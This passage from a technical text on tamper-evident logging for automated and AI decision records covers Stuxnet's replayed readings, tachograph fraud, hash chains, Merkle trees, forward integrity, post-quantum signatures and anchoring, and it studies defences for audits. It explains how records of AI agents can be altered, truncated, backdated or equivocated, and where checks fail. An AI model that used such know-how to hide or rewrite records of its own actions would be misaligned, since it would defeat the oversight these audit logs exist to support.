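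According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the attack stayed hidden because the malicious code sat between the controller's electrical signals and its legitimate program. The code recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while the attack ran, so the control-room screens and any software alarms received the old values. The legitimate program kept running on these false inputs, but its commands no longer had any effect. The security company Symantec also found that the code replayed normal values and stopped operators from changing the valve settings during an attack.

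The later and more famous version, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, suspended the legitimate program, so any screen that showed the speed would have stayed at the last normal value. Centrifuges normally spin at a constant speed, so a frozen number would have looked right. Langner says many accounts wrongly attribute the looped readings to this version.

Stuxnet mostly fits the replay row of the attack space. The attackers needed no model of the plant to loop the readings, but they did need detailed knowledge of its valves, pressure sensors and their calibration to strain the centrifuges without destroying hundreds at once.

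If the infected controller had kept signed decision records, they would have contained the looped values, and the signatures would have been valid. Evidence of the attack had to come from somewhere Stuxnet did not control. Langner suggests that staff in the hall could have heard the later version if they had taken off their ear protection, since at least 164 centrifuges slowed from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then sped up again. The extent of the damage remains unclear. Langner found no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and acknowledges that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

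### Tachographs in lorries

A tachograph records when a lorry is moving and how long its driver has worked. Most heavy vehicles in Europe carry one so that authorities can enforce limits on driving hours, and investigators also use the data after accidents. The EU proposed replacing the older devices with digital ones that use smartcards. Anderson warned in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* that the new system would be extremely vulnerable to forged cards and to "system-level manipulation".

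Digital tachographs became standard in new vehicles in 2006. The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that they encrypted the data from the gearbox sensor and would record any attempt to interfere with it. Some drivers responded by putting a magnet on the sensor. Commercial Motor also reported that magistrates in Rochdale fined one driver £200 for doing this, after his tachograph had shown him at rest while he was driving. The magnet corrupted the measurement before the equipment encrypted it, so he didn't need to break the encryption.

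Commercial Motor's *Tampering with evidence* (2010) observed that the recording devices were supposed to make recording tamper-proof but had not done so. The EU's Directive 2009/4/EC had already described devices installed to defraud the system as a new threat and called for dedicated checks at the roadside and on company premises.

Sometimes the employer wanted to cheat and the driver didn't. *Dutch drivers use magnets to commit digitach fraud* (de Jong, 2008) reported that a Dutch driver faced dismissal for refusing to use a magnet, and that the driver's union publicized the case. The employer in that account fits the model of an operator with something to hide, and the driver's refusal shows why such an operator can't count on its staff. According to the transport news site Trans.INFO, under guidance in force since 2020, Spanish prosecutors are to pursue such manipulation as a crime and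 find out whether the employer took part.

It is hard to say how common tachograph fraud is. An inspector quoted in Trans.INFO's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation* said that between 5 and 30 per cent of inspections uncovered manipulation. The figure rises when inspectors learn the latest method and falls when cheats invent another, so a low figure may only mean that inspectors don't yet know the current method. If inspectors choose lorries that already look suspicious, even the high figure is weak evidence of how common manipulation is among lorries in general.

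The EU later added a source of evidence independent of the gearbox. A regulation reproduced by EU Monitor covers "smart" tachographs, which record the vehicle's position at certain points in the working day and support remote early detection of possible manipulation. A magnet on the gearbox sensor doesn't change the recorded position, so a lorry logged as parked all morning would look suspicious if its position had changed by 200 kilometres.

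### Which property each attack breaks

The table below lists which of the eight properties of a trustworthy record each attack directly breaks. Compliance with rules doesn't appear because none of these attacks necessarily breaks it. A false chlorine reading may lead the model to command more than 4 mg/L, but a recorder that hasn't been tampered with will then log the failed check.

| Attack | Where the attacker needs access | Property broken |
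|---|---|---|
| False data injection on a reading | Sensor, or its link to the controller | Truth about the world |
| Replay of old readings | Sensor link, or the controller's inputs | Truth about the world |
| Command substitution after the recorder | Command channel | Truth about the world, because the equipment did not carry out the recorded command |
| Command substitution before the recorder | Link between the model and the recorder | Known origin, because the named model did not produce the recorded output |
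| Covert attack | Sensor link and command channel | Truth about the world |
| Alteration | Stored log, plus the key if the false record is to pass a signature check | Unaltered content |
| Deletion | Stored log, or the link that carries records to it | Completeness |
| Truncation | End of the stored log | Completeness |
| Reordering | Stored log, or the link that carries records to it | Fixed order |
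| Backdating | Recorder or its clock | Reliable time |
| Equivocation | The copies that checkers receive, plus the key if the log is signed | Single history |
| Suppression at source | Recorder, or a route that bypasses it | Completeness |
| Fabrication at source | Recorder, or whatever supplies its data | Truth about the world if the readings are false; known origin if the output or model hash is false |

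## Detecting altered or reordered records

A separate signature on each record protects only that record, so the signatures remain valid if someone swaps two records. A recorder can also protect the order by making each record's hash depend on all the records before it.

### A hash chain on three dosing records

A hash chain feeds each hash into the next:

*h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>i</sub>)*

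Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the canonical encoding of record *i*, ‖ joins two byte strings end to end, and *h<sub>0</sub>* is a fixed starting value, such as a string of zeros. The latest hash is the head of the log.

Take records 48212, 48213 and 48214 from the water plant and call them *r<sub>1</sub>*, *r<sub>2</sub>* and *r<sub>3</sub>*. The recorder computes

*h<sub>1</sub> = H(h<sub>0</sub> ‖ r<sub>1</sub>)*

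*h<sub>2</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ r<sub>2</sub>)*

*h<sub>3</sub> = H(h<sub>2</sub> ‖ r<sub>3</sub>)*

The employee then changes the dose in *r<sub>2</sub>* from 6.10 to 2.10 but leaves the stored hashes alone. A checker who recomputes the chain from the start gets these results, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Record | Dose now in the file | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
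| *r<sub>1</sub>* | 2.10 mg/L | 51c8… | 51c8… | Match |
| *r<sub>2</sub>* | 2.10 mg/L (was 6.10) | e07a… | a61d… | Fail |
| *r<sub>3</sub>* | 2.08 mg/L | 3b94… | 0f52… | Fail |

The hash of *r<sub>3</sub>* fails although *r<sub>3</sub>* is unchanged, because that hash is computed from the changed *h<sub>2</sub>*. Every later hash that day fails as well, so the first failure marks the altered record. If a checker instead recomputes each hash from the stored previous hash, only *r<sub>2</sub>* fails, because the stored *h<sub>2</sub>* and the unchanged *r<sub>3</sub>* still produce the stored *h<sub>3</sub>*. Swapping *r<sub>2</sub>* and *r<sub>3</sub>* also breaks the chain, because *H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ r<sub>3</sub>)* differs from *H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ r<sub>2</sub>)*.

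Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that the head commits to the whole sequence. If two different logs of the same length had the same head, then at the last position where the inputs to *H* differ, two different inputs would give the same hash. That would be a collision, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256.

The proof is weaker for logs of different lengths. A backwards comparison can reach the start of the shorter log first, and then some hash in the longer log must equal the starting value. Kao claims this is a collision too, but a collision needs two different inputs with the same hash, and here there is only one input that hashes to the starting value. Finding such an input for SHA-256 is also impractical, and a checker who stores the log's length with the head can ignore the problem.

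### An employee who can rewrite the whole file

The employee did not have to leave the old hashes in place. *H* uses no secret, so the employee could have recomputed the hash of record 48213 and the 38,186 hashes after it. A laptop can do this in well under a second. The resulting chain is consistent, so a checker who has only the file can't tell it from an original.

The forgery fails if someone else already holds the head. Suppose the recorder sends the head to the regulator at midnight and the employee edits the log an hour later. The rewritten chain ends in a head that doesn't match the regulator's copy, which the employee can't change. An edit made at 18:00, before the head is sent, may still go undetected if the recorder continues from the forged chain, because the regulator then receives a head that commits to the false record.

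In *Large-scale conversational data auditability via cryptographic commitments and hash-chained audit-ledger verification*, Ortiz-Gárces, Palacios and colleagues (2026) built a hash-chained ledger for 3,971,887 records of chatbot conversations. They tampered with it in five ways, and their checks detected all five. But they acknowledge that an attacker who controls all the stored files could change records and rebuild a consistent chain, unless a checkpoint exists outside the attacker's control.

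A MAC on each link also stops an employee without the key from rebuilding the chain, but it doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the recorder and gets the key stored in it.

### Forward integrity

Forward integrity limits what such an intruder can do. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee introduced the idea in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey soon applied it to logs on machines that an attacker might later control. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) cites their work as part of the basis for a new system that seals AI agents' records.

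The recorder never keeps a key for long. In a simple version, it changes the key after every record:

1. Before midnight, the recorder and the checker agree on a random key *k<sub>0</sub>*. The checker keeps a copy away from the plant.
2. For record *i*, the recorder computes a tag with the current key, *t<sub>i</sub> = MAC<sub>k<sub>i</sub></sub>(h<sub>i</sub>)*, and stores it with the record.
3. The recorder computes the next key, *k<sub>i+1</sub> = H(k<sub>i</sub>)*.
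4. It erases *k<sub>i</sub>*.

If an intruder seizes the recorder at 14:00, just before record 50,400, and finds *k<sub>50400</sub>* in its memory, the intruder can compute every later key by hashing. But to forge record 48,213, the intruder would need the key from 2,187 steps earlier and would have to run *H* backwards to get it. The checker avoids this difficulty by hashing forward from *k<sub>0</sub>* to compute every key of the day.

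Changing the key less often saves a little work but exposes more records. If the recorder changed its key only on the hour, an intruder who arrived at 13:59 could rewrite everything since 13:00, including record 48213.

Records made from the break-in onwards remain exposed. The intruder can also delete the latest records, and evolving keys alone don't always reveal this. The erasure in step 4 must leave no copy of the key, which is hard to ensure. Flash memory can keep old copies of overwritten data, and a technician who backs up the recorder's memory at 09:00 also saves a key that can be used to forge records for the rest of the day.

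The shared starting key has the usual weakness of a MAC, since a regulator who can check the tags could also forge them. Forward-secure signatures avoid this by giving checkers a public key and the recorder a series of private keys to erase, but they take more computation. And if the plant's owner copied *k<sub>0</sub>* before handing over the recorder, erasing the later keys does not stop the owner from forging records. Forward integrity protects records made before a key is stolen, but it offers little protection against an operator who planned to cheat from the start.

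### Merkle trees and short proofs

An insurer may want to check only record 48213. To check it against the midnight head of a hash chain, the insurer needs that record, the hash before it and all 38,186 later records. Processing them takes time, and if they came from a delivery robot, they would also show the insurer where the robot went for the rest of the day.

A Merkle tree solves both problems. The recorder hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the head, remains. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing one record changes every hash above it, up to the head.

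With four records whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the head is

*H(1 ‖ H(1 ‖ a ‖ b) ‖ H(1 ‖ c ‖ d))*

where each record's own hash has the form *H(0 ‖ r)*. The prefixes 0 and 1 stop a forger from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. To show that the second record belongs to the log, the plant sends the record along with *a* and *H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)*. The insurer computes *b* from the record, combines it with *a*, combines the result with the other hash, and compares the outcome with the head. This is an inclusion proof, and it needs one hash for each level of the tree.

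A day's log has 86,400 records. It needs a binary tree with 17 levels, which can hold 131,072 records, because 16 levels can hold only 65,536. The proof therefore needs 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes in total. A tree for a whole year would hold 31,536,000 records, and its proof would need only 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is covered by one head. The regulator may have received one head at noon and another at midnight, and also wants to know that nobody changed the morning's records in between. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a "history tree" that makes this check efficient. It is a Merkle tree that grows to the right as records arrive, and anyone can reconstruct an earlier head by treating the later records as empty.

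Suppose the regulator has one head from when the log held three records and another from when it held seven. The plant sends five hashes: one covering records 1 and 2, one for record 3, one for record 4, one covering records 5 and 6, and one for record 7. The regulator recomputes the old head from the hashes covering the first three records, and the new head from all five. If both match, the two versions of the log begin with the same three records, although the regulator has not seen any of them. Crosby and Wallach's upper limit for such a consistency proof is 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes, for a tree of 17 levels.

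They tested a prototype on system logs from 13 university servers, repeating four million entries 20 times to make 80 million. A proof for a randomly chosen entry averaged 3,100 bytes, whereas a hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes. The prototype added 1,750 entries a second on a desktop processor of the time, with 83 per cent of the processing time spent signing the heads. Without signing, it added 10,500 a second. These speeds are only a rough guide because the prototype used SHA-1 and 1024-bit DSA, both too weak for a new system today.

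Looking up old records was slower. The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries in its main memory but only 32 a second for entries scattered across the disk, which is still plenty for an accident investigation.

Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the first record, which fits the water plant's operator better than the assumption behind forward integrity. But their design requires somebody to keep asking for proofs, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a particular head can tamper with the records it covers. It also requires at least one honest auditor, and the devices that submit records must promptly pass on the heads they receive.

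### Fast logs: Nitro

Any of these methods can easily handle one record a second. The computer inside a robot or a recorder may also keep an operating system audit log of events such as programs starting and files opening. An intruder leaves traces in this log, but it grows much faster than one record a second.

Ordinary audit loggers place each entry in a queue before writing it to disk. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder who gains full control of the machine during that short delay can edit the queue. The paper's system, Nitro, computes a tag for each entry immediately, inside the core of the Linux operating system. It does this with eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs there without a rebuild of the operating system.

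Nitro keeps a secret state *S*, a key *K* and one running tag *T*. For each entry *M* it computes

*T ← T ⊕ MAC<sub>K</sub>(M)*

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. It then derives a new state and a new key from *S* and overwrites the old ones, which gives it forward integrity. The ⊕ operation produces the same result in any order, so it might seem to allow reordering. But each position has its own key, and swapping two different entries pairs each with the wrong key and changes the tag.

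Nitro also periodically saves an encrypted copy of the running tag with the log. If these copies were unencrypted, an intruder could take an old tag, delete every entry after it, and present the shortened log as complete. The copies also help an auditor locate damage, because the entries before the last matching copy are intact. QuickLog2, an earlier system, keeps a single tag for a whole batch, so one changed entry makes the batch fail the check without showing where the change is.

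To save time, each processor core has its own state, key and tag. On the researchers' machine, with 36 logical cores, the keys and states took up about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes of secrets in KennyLoggings, an earlier system. Each tag fixes the order of only its own core's entries, so an investigator has to use other evidence, such as recorded times, to put entries from different cores in order.

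In seven stress tests, each repeated 30 times, Nitro lost between 0 and 2.17 per cent of log data, while QuickLog2 lost between 31 and 98 per cent. The researchers report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in these tests and 2 to 10 times better in everyday tasks such as web browsing. When they added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger that had none, eAudit's losses rose from at most 5 per cent to between 10 and 52 per cent, which suggests that the cryptography was only part of the problem.

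These are the developers' own measurements on a large server, so Nitro may perform differently on a small pump controller. If a system loses even one entry after adding it to the running tag, the tag no longer matches the log, and an overload can look like tampering.

A variant called Nitro-R drops near-duplicate entries before tagging the rest, which cut the extra processing by another 34 per cent on average. It suits an operating system's log, but a similar filter would be a bad choice for a chlorine controller. The controller may command the same dose for minutes at a time, so most of its decisions would go unrecorded.

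Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric, a newer system, seals each AI agent session as a whole with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. It rejected all three kinds of tampering its developer tested. In a trial with 314 machines it lost no sessions, but it accepted only 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest one per cent took at least 26.8 seconds. The delay came from how the software queued its work. A command to a pump couldn't wait that long, so a plant using such a system would have to carry out commands before sealing the records.

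### Records of constant size

Decision records vary in length, and the length alone can reveal something about their contents. In a hospital, for example, an unusually large record may show that a patient had a scan. Kao proposes making every field a hash so that all records are the same size. One layout has eight fields, for the job, model, code, input, output, policy, software environment and a link to earlier records. With eight 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte signature, each record is 320 bytes.

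At the water plant this would come to 27.6 megabytes a day, regardless of how many sensors the controller read. Speed would not be an obstacle either. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) reports about 35,000 records a second on a single server thread, in a system built by Kao's own company.

An investigator can use hashes to check a reading, but can't learn from the constant-size record alone that the dose was 6.10. The plant must therefore also store the original values for as long as it keeps the evidence. Hashing a single chlorine reading also doesn't keep it secret, because there are only a few hundred plausible readings and anyone can hash them all and look for a match.

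### Signatures that must last for decades

A dispute about illness from contaminated water might begin 20 years after the exposure. By then, the signatures on the log may no longer be reliable evidence. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve with Shor's algorithm. Someone with such a computer could work out the plant's private key from its public key and sign a new version of record 48213 dated 2026. Kao calls this "harvest now, forge later" because an attacker can copy the log today and wait for such a computer to become available.

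Quantum computers threaten hash functions much less than they threaten signatures. Known quantum methods speed up attacks on SHA-256 but leave them impractical. If the regulator still has the midnight head from 2026, it can detect a changed record even when anyone can forge the plant's signature.

*Formal Decision Traces* proposes using ML-DSA for AI decision records. NIST published this scheme as the standard FIPS 204 in 2024. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve these problems, even with a quantum computer, but mathematicians have studied them for less time than the problems behind older schemes.

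Kao examines what a log signed with such a scheme can guarantee. Cryptographers often express a guarantee as a game and call a design secure if every realistic attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. In Kao's three games, the attacker has a quantum computer, can copy the log and can have the recorder produce evidence for events the attacker chooses.

| Game | How the attacker wins | What the proof assumes |
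|---|---|---|
| Audit integrity | By producing valid evidence that the recorder never generated | Nobody can forge a signature or find a hash collision |
| Non-equivocation | By producing two different logs that both pass their checks and have the same head | Nobody can find a hash collision |
| Binding | By making one piece of evidence valid for two different events | Nobody can find a hash collision |

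The proofs also treat the hash function's outputs as truly random and assume that the signing key never leaves trusted hardware, so they don't cover an intruder who extracts the key.

The non-equivocation game doesn't cover every kind of equivocation. An operator can give the regulator and the insurer logs with different heads without winning the game, so the two recipients still have to compare heads. The proof of audit integrity also has a gap. It counts a second valid signature on an honest record as a forgery, but ruling out such signatures takes a stronger assumption than the standard one. The gap does little practical harm because the record hasn't changed. Kao's 2026 paper avoids the issue by counting only evidence for new events.

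### A signature on every record or one a minute

ML-DSA signatures are much larger than Ed25519 signatures. The following table uses the sizes that Kao lists and counts only the signatures.

| Scheme | Size of one signature | Every record (86,400 a day) | One a minute (1,440 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 5.5 MB | 0.09 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 286 MB | 4.8 MB |
| ML-DSA-87, with a larger safety margin | 4,627 bytes | 400 MB | 6.7 MB |

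Over 30 years, signing every record with ML-DSA-65 would produce about 3.1 terabytes of signatures, while signing once a minute would produce 52 gigabytes. A data centre could store either amount, but a recorder with a small memory card and a slow radio link might have trouble storing and sending the 286 megabytes a day produced by signing every record.

One signature a minute can protect all 60 records because the recorder signs the head, which commits to everything before it. Records can wait up to a minute to be signed, so if an intruder seizes the recorder 50 seconds after the last signature, the latest 50 records are unsigned. A plant can cover most of that gap by also giving each record a MAC with an evolving key, which adds at most 32 bytes per record. For the chlorine controller, this combination seems better than signing every record with ML-DSA.

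On a server, computing time matters less than storage. Kao reports that one processor core can make about 5,000 ML-DSA-65 signatures a second, or about 35,000 with Ed25519. SLH-DSA, an alternative that relies only on hash functions, is far slower. One version makes about five signatures a second, each 7,856 bytes long. Each signature would take about a fifth of the controller's one-second cycle, so the recorder should compute it in the background.

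### Renewing old signatures

Millions of existing records have only older signatures. Someone has to renew them before the old scheme breaks, because afterwards nobody can tell a genuine old signature from a forged one. Kao describes three ways to manage the change. For new records, the recorder can add both an old and a new signature, so a forger has to break both schemes. For old records, a trusted service can sign each one again, or it can build a Merkle tree over a large batch and sign only the tree's head.

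Signing a year of chlorine records one by one with ML-DSA-65 would take a single processor core under two hours but add 104 gigabytes of signatures. Signing one tree head per day instead takes 365 signatures, which total about 1.2 megabytes. To check a single record, an investigator then also needs its 17-hash inclusion proof.

A renewed signature shows only that the log existed in this form on the day of renewal. If the employee changed record 48213 in 2026 and the plant renews its signatures in 2032, the new signature protects the false value. The renewal service should therefore check the old signatures and any heads that outsiders hold before it signs. It should also rehash the records with a current hash function, because signing only the old head would leave the log dependent on the old hash function, which might weaken too.

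Linked timestamping reduces the dependence on keys. A timestamping service collects hashes from many customers, links them in a chain or tree, and regularly publishes the head somewhere public and hard to change, such as a newspaper. Once the head is published, even the service can't insert a backdated entry. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamps in 1990, mainly so that customers wouldn't have to trust the service. Crosby and Wallach show that a history tree can be used for this purpose, and that a customer can later prove when a document was added without needing the service's help.

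If the plant submits its head at 13:30 and the service publishes at 14:00, record 48213 must have existed in its present form by 14:00. That doesn't prove that the controller made the decision at 13:23:33, because an employee could have written the record at 13:29 with an earlier time in it. More frequent submissions leave less time for backdating.

### When someone has a right to erasure

European data-protection law lets people have their personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. The chlorine log contains little personal data, but a delivery robot's log may show where a customer lives. Removing a record from a hash chain breaks every later link, so with a simple design the operator must choose between granting the customer's request and preserving the evidence.

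The usual way out is to keep personal data outside the chain and put only its hash inside. Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues store conversations separately in this way. An operator can then delete the data, and the chain remains intact. But a hash of an address is easy to guess in a town with 20,000 addresses. They therefore also tested hashes made with a secret key, which prevent guessing by anyone without the key. For erasure, a separate random value for each record works better than one key for all of them:

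*c = H(s ‖ d)*

The recorder puts *c* in the chain and stores the random value *s* with the data *d*. Deleting both *s* and *d* leaves *c*, a hash that nobody can realistically match to an address. Lawyers may still dispute whether the hash counts as personal data.

A dishonest operator could also use a customer's privacy as an excuse to erase the record of an awkward decision. After the deletion, a checker can confirm that a record stood at a certain place in the log but not what it contained. Hashing each field separately, as Kao's layout does, limits the problem because the operator can delete the customer's address and keep the robot's speed and steering command. Each erasure should also have its own record, giving the reason and the person who approved it.

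Scheduled deletion needs a different method because it removes large numbers of records at once. Crosby and Wallach's "safe deletion" gives each record attributes, such as whether the operator must keep it, and combines them at every level of the tree. The operator can then delete whole branches and prove that they contained nothing marked for keeping. In a test on four million entries, the prototype removed 98 per cent of them in 14 seconds. The operator has to choose the attributes when starting the log, so the method suits a fixed retention period better than an unexpected deletion request from one customer. Auditors must also finish any checks that depend on a branch before the operator deletes it.

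An AI agent's log sometimes includes data it should never have contained, such as a password. NovaFabric removes such secrets and adds a signed statement recording the removal. In tests, a repaired set of rules removed all 14 kinds of planted credentials and left nine harmless decoys alone. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that such evidence is only as reliable as whoever holds the signing key.

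## Detecting missing and conflicting records

Nothing in a hash chain marks where it ends. If someone removes *r<sub>3</sub>* from the three dosing records, *r<sub>1</sub>*, *r<sub>2</sub>* and *h<sub>2</sub>* remain, and *h<sub>2</sub>* was the correct head a second earlier. If a chain satisfies

*h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>i</sub>)* for every *i* from 1 to *n*

then it also does so for every *i* up to any smaller number *m*. Every prefix of a valid chain is therefore a valid chain. An employee who deletes the last hour of the chlorine log leaves a shorter log that passes the check, and needs no key to do it.

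In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a prototype that records what AI agents do with software tools. They edited or deleted one event at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last event because no later record depended on it.

A checker who knows how long a log used to be can detect that it has been truncated. The earlier length doesn't help when an engineer's test program bypasses the recorder, because no record of that decision ever existed. If an operator keeps one log for the regulator and a different one for the insurer, both may be the right length and have no gaps. To detect the conflict, each recipient has to find out what the other received.

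### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

If the records in a log are numbered, deleting one from the middle leaves a gap, and renumbering the later records to hide it would change their hashes. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a research prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a policy and records each decision. When the prototype restarts, it accepts a log of *N* records only if their numbers run from 0 to *N* − 1 without a gap. An older valid copy of the log would also pass this test, and Beshane acknowledges that the prototype doesn't defend against someone restoring one.

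If the controller numbers its decisions before sending them to the recorder, a record lost on the way leaves a gap in the sequence. There is no gap if the recorder assigns the numbers as records arrive. The engineer's test program might not use the controller's counter, so the pump should also store the number of each command it carries out. A command with no number, or with a number missing from the log, would then suggest an unrecorded decision.

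A car's event log, unlike the chlorine log, may go an hour without a new entry. Designers can fill such gaps with heartbeats, which are records the system writes at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. If the car wrote one every minute and included the number of events so far, an owner who erased a takeover request would also have to change every later heartbeat to hide the deletion. The owner could still cut off the end of the log, including its heartbeats.

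Sending the heartbeats to an outsider makes this much harder to hide. It also helps distinguish the power failure at the water plant from the deleted hour, since both left identical logs. If the regulator received signed heartbeats until midnight, the controller was running and somebody removed or lost its records. If the heartbeats stopped at 23:00, a power failure is more plausible, although someone may have blocked the network link. Each heartbeat's signature needs to cover a time and a sequence number, or an attacker could keep resending an old heartbeat.

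### A witness for the length and the head

A witness outside the operator's control can store two values, the number of records *n* and the head *h<sub>n</sub>*. When someone later presents a log *L′*, the checker accepts it only if

*|L′| ≥ n*, and the first *n* records of *L′* produce the head *h<sub>n</sub>*

Suppose the witness received both values at midnight, with *n* = 86,400. The log with the deleted hour has 82,800 records, so it fails the first condition. If the employee fills the hour with 3,600 invented records, the log fails the second. The witness never has to see the chlorine readings. A count and a SHA-256 hash take up about 40 bytes, so even a message every ten minutes adds up to only 2.1 megabytes a year.

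The witness should reject any count lower than the last one it received and require a consistency proof that the new head extends the old one. If it simply replaced each message with the next, an employee with the signing key could get it to accept the count and head of a shortened log.

A machine that receives commands can provide a partial check on the operator's records. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 returns a signed receipt for each decision, and whoever keeps the receipt can challenge the operator to produce the matching record. At the water plant, the pump's local controller could keep the receipts, but the plant also owns the pump, so a determined operator could erase both the receipts and the records.

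### How many records remain exposed

Anchoring publishes the head somewhere the operator can't change it, so that any checker can use it. Until the next anchor, someone who controls both the log and the signing key can rewrite the latest records without being detected. With one record a second and an anchor every ten minutes, the maximum is

*exposed records = rate × interval = 1 per second × 600 seconds = 600*

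Suppose a plant anchors its log by publishing the head of the chain at 13:20 and 13:30. The controller makes decision 48213 at 13:23:33, so an employee with the key has 6 minutes and 27 seconds to change the recorded value from 6.10 to 2.10 and rebuild the chain. The 13:30 anchor then commits to whatever the log contains, even if it is false. If the plant published the head only at midnight, the employee would have more than ten and a half hours.

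Evolving keys don't protect the log against an operator who kept a copy of the starting key, so only the interval between anchors limits how much that operator can change without being detected.

The figure of 600 is also correct only if the anchors go out on time. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator may delay them deliberately, and that a network outage has the same effect. Somebody outside the plant therefore has to watch for late anchors. If the 13:30 anchor arrives at 15:00, a checker should treat 6,000 records as exposed, even if the operator blames the internet connection.

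### Blockchains as anchors

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend under shared rules, which makes it very hard for any one company to rewrite an old entry. Agent Flight Recorder uses one as its anchor. It encodes each event canonically and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 events it builds a Merkle tree with root *M<sub>t</sub>* and computes

*R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)*

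It publishes only *R<sub>t</sub>*, a hash of the previous root and some identifying details. Each root depends on the one before, so removing a whole batch of 100 events leaves a break that a checker can find.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for 100 such anchors on a test network, then estimated prices for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in batches. Applied to the chlorine controller's 86,400 records a day, their prices give these costs:

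| Time between anchors | Records exposed | Anchors per day | Daily cost on Ethereum | Daily cost on a rollup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 | 8,640 | $59,486 | $19.83 |
| 100 seconds | 100 | 864 | $5,949 | $1.98 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 144 | $991 | $0.33 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 24 | $165 | $0.06 |

Network fees and currency prices fluctuate, so the ratios between the rows are more reliable than the dollar amounts. On a rollup, limiting the exposed records to 100 would cost two dollars a day, so cost hardly justifies leaving 600 exposed.

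Recording an event added a median of about 48 microseconds. The slowest one per cent of events took at least 30 milliseconds, because the prototype signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. A production system could sign these transactions in the background.

With batching and anchoring switched on, the prototype detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the tests and raised no false alarms. These results confirm that the design works as intended, but they are weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed, because the tests used ten positions in a synthetic log. The team used the study's only real data, from 38 actions by coding agents, to measure speed. Detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires a copy of the log, or at least later evidence, on another machine. If the operator loses the stored events, the anchor shows that a log existed but can't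 restore its contents.

*Tamper-Evident Provenance for Secure IoT Edge Actuation with Signature-Independent On-Chain Commitments* (Tsai, Hsieh and Chang, 2026) covers devices that control equipment, using a 3D printer in a factory as its example. The device signs a record of each decision and keeps the record and signature in ordinary storage. A program on the Sui blockchain stores the time, a one-byte code for the signature scheme and a 32-byte hash of the record. The program also stores the device's public keys and the dates when each was valid, so that an auditor in 2035 can find the key the device was using in 2026.

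Those registered keys matter because a forger can invent a record, hash it and sign it with a new key, producing a bundle that is internally consistent. In a test, such a forgery passed every check that used only the bundle but failed when the auditor compared it with the blockchain.

Storing only a hash keeps the cost the same regardless of the record's size. Tsai and colleagues paid the same fee to commit a record of 634 bytes and one of about two megabytes. A hash also fits within Sui's limit of 16,384 bytes for a single transaction argument, whereas one type of quantum-resistant signature they tried is 17,088 bytes long. They found the design saves almost nothing for Ed25519 signatures, which are much shorter.

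They ran the blockchain tests on a private copy of Sui and the signing tests on one Raspberry Pi 5, so neither set of results comes from a working factory. Their system anchors every decision separately, which would mean 86,400 transactions a day for the chlorine controller. For devices that decide often, they suggest grouping decisions into Merkle batches. A device that is offline can sign now and anchor later, but a long delay gives a dishonest owner time to invent records. They recommend reporting both the decision time and the anchoring time, and having a policy on how large a gap is acceptable.

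According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a blockchain has a particular advantage when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust, and neither team claims that everyone needs one. If the parties have agreed, a timestamping service or a shared transparency log may be simpler and cheaper. The water plant already has a regulator that could store 40 bytes every ten minutes, so a blockchain would add little. It would be more useful for a delivery robot that crosses several companies' premises.

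### Comparing heads between checkers

The regulator and the insurer can easily prove equivocation by comparing the signed heads they each hold. Suppose both heads cover 48,600 records, but the regulator's begins 7d1e and the insurer's begins c240. A log of that length can have only one head, so the plant's key has signed two histories. The two signatures prove this, and the plant can't accuse the regulator of inventing one. If the heads cover different numbers of records, the checkers can ask the plant for a consistency proof instead.

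Certificate Transparency applies this idea to the web. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a site belongs to whoever claims to run it, but a careless or dishonest issuer can create a false one. Log operators therefore record certificates in public Merkle trees and sign the tree heads, and anyone can search the logs for certificates that should not exist. The signed heads and consistency proofs let people check that an operator has only added entries to a log. They still have to compare the heads they receive, since an operator could show each of them a different tree.

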